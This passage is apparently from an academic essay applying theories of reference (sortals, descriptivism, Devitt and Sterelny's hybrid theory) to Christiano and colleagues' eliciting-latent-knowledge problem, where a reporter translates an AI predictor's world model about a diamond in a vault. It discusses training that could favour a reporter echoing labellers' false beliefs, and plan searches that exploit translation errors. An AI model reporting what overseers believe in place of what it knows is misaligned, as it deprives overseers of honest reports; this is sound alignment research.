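Christiano and colleagues want a training method that works whatever the predictor learns. To meet that standard, a repair must work even if people cannot discover their mistake.

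Asking people does not meet it. They would confirm the false sortal, or choose the candidate that looks right to them.

Naming the nearest thing seems better, because the correction comes from the machine. But labellers who are sure that diamonds consist of indivisible atoms will mark the correction as an error, and training would then favour a reporter that repeated their belief. In an appendix on errors in the training data, Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only when a human is confident that it is worse than some alternative. This protects honest answers to questions that people find difficult, but it would rarely help here, because people are usually sure what sort of thing a diamond is.

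The other two repairs don't require anyone to notice the mistake, but either can fail. A strange candidate can block the fallback to a broader sortal, and a description of the causal role may fit the fake. Comparing histories is more robust. A stone that has stayed on its pedestal since someone put it there has an ordinary history under any physics, so the guard's false theory of matter doesn't affect the comparison. This comparison might well be enough to handle a deep physical mismatch, but in a messy world model, developers might not be able to recognise an ordinary history.

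### Descriptivism again

The objection to the hybrid theory was that it, like descriptivism, lets a speaker's mistake prevent a word from referring. Developers can partly answer this because they use the sortal to narrow a search. When the search finds nothing, they can conclude that they chose a bad sortal and try another.

The sortals behind ordinary words also commit speakers to less than a theory of matter does. Jewellers in 1900 could ground "diamond" under the sortal "stone", and diamonds still counted as stones after physicists discovered the nucleus. AIXI-atomic fails because its programmers wrote a whole theory into its goal. Its failure is therefore better evidence against rich descriptions than against Devitt and Sterelny's sortals. However, a sufficiently alien model might have nothing that fits even "stone".

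The charge still seems right as an objection to using the hybrid theory as a standard of correctness. If every grounding of "diamond" relied on a false sortal, the strict theory implies that "the diamond is there" has never been true. The direct translator would be wrong to say it even with the diamond in plain view. Developers who replace the sortal because this result is absurd are already judging translations by some other standard, probably the word's causal role.

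The comparison with human speakers is also too optimistic in two ways. After physicists discovered the nucleus, people kept handling diamonds and calling them "diamonds", and these new groundings could make up for any defects in the old ones. The reporter's translation, however, doesn't change after training unless developers train it again. The vault's search for plans may also favour situations in which the translation goes wrong, whereas people rarely look for situations in which a human word does.

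People who share a language can also correct one another. The chemists who gave up phlogiston could explain to their colleagues what was wrong with the idea. In the vault, the better theory is inside the predictor, and the guard can learn about it only through the translation that is in doubt.
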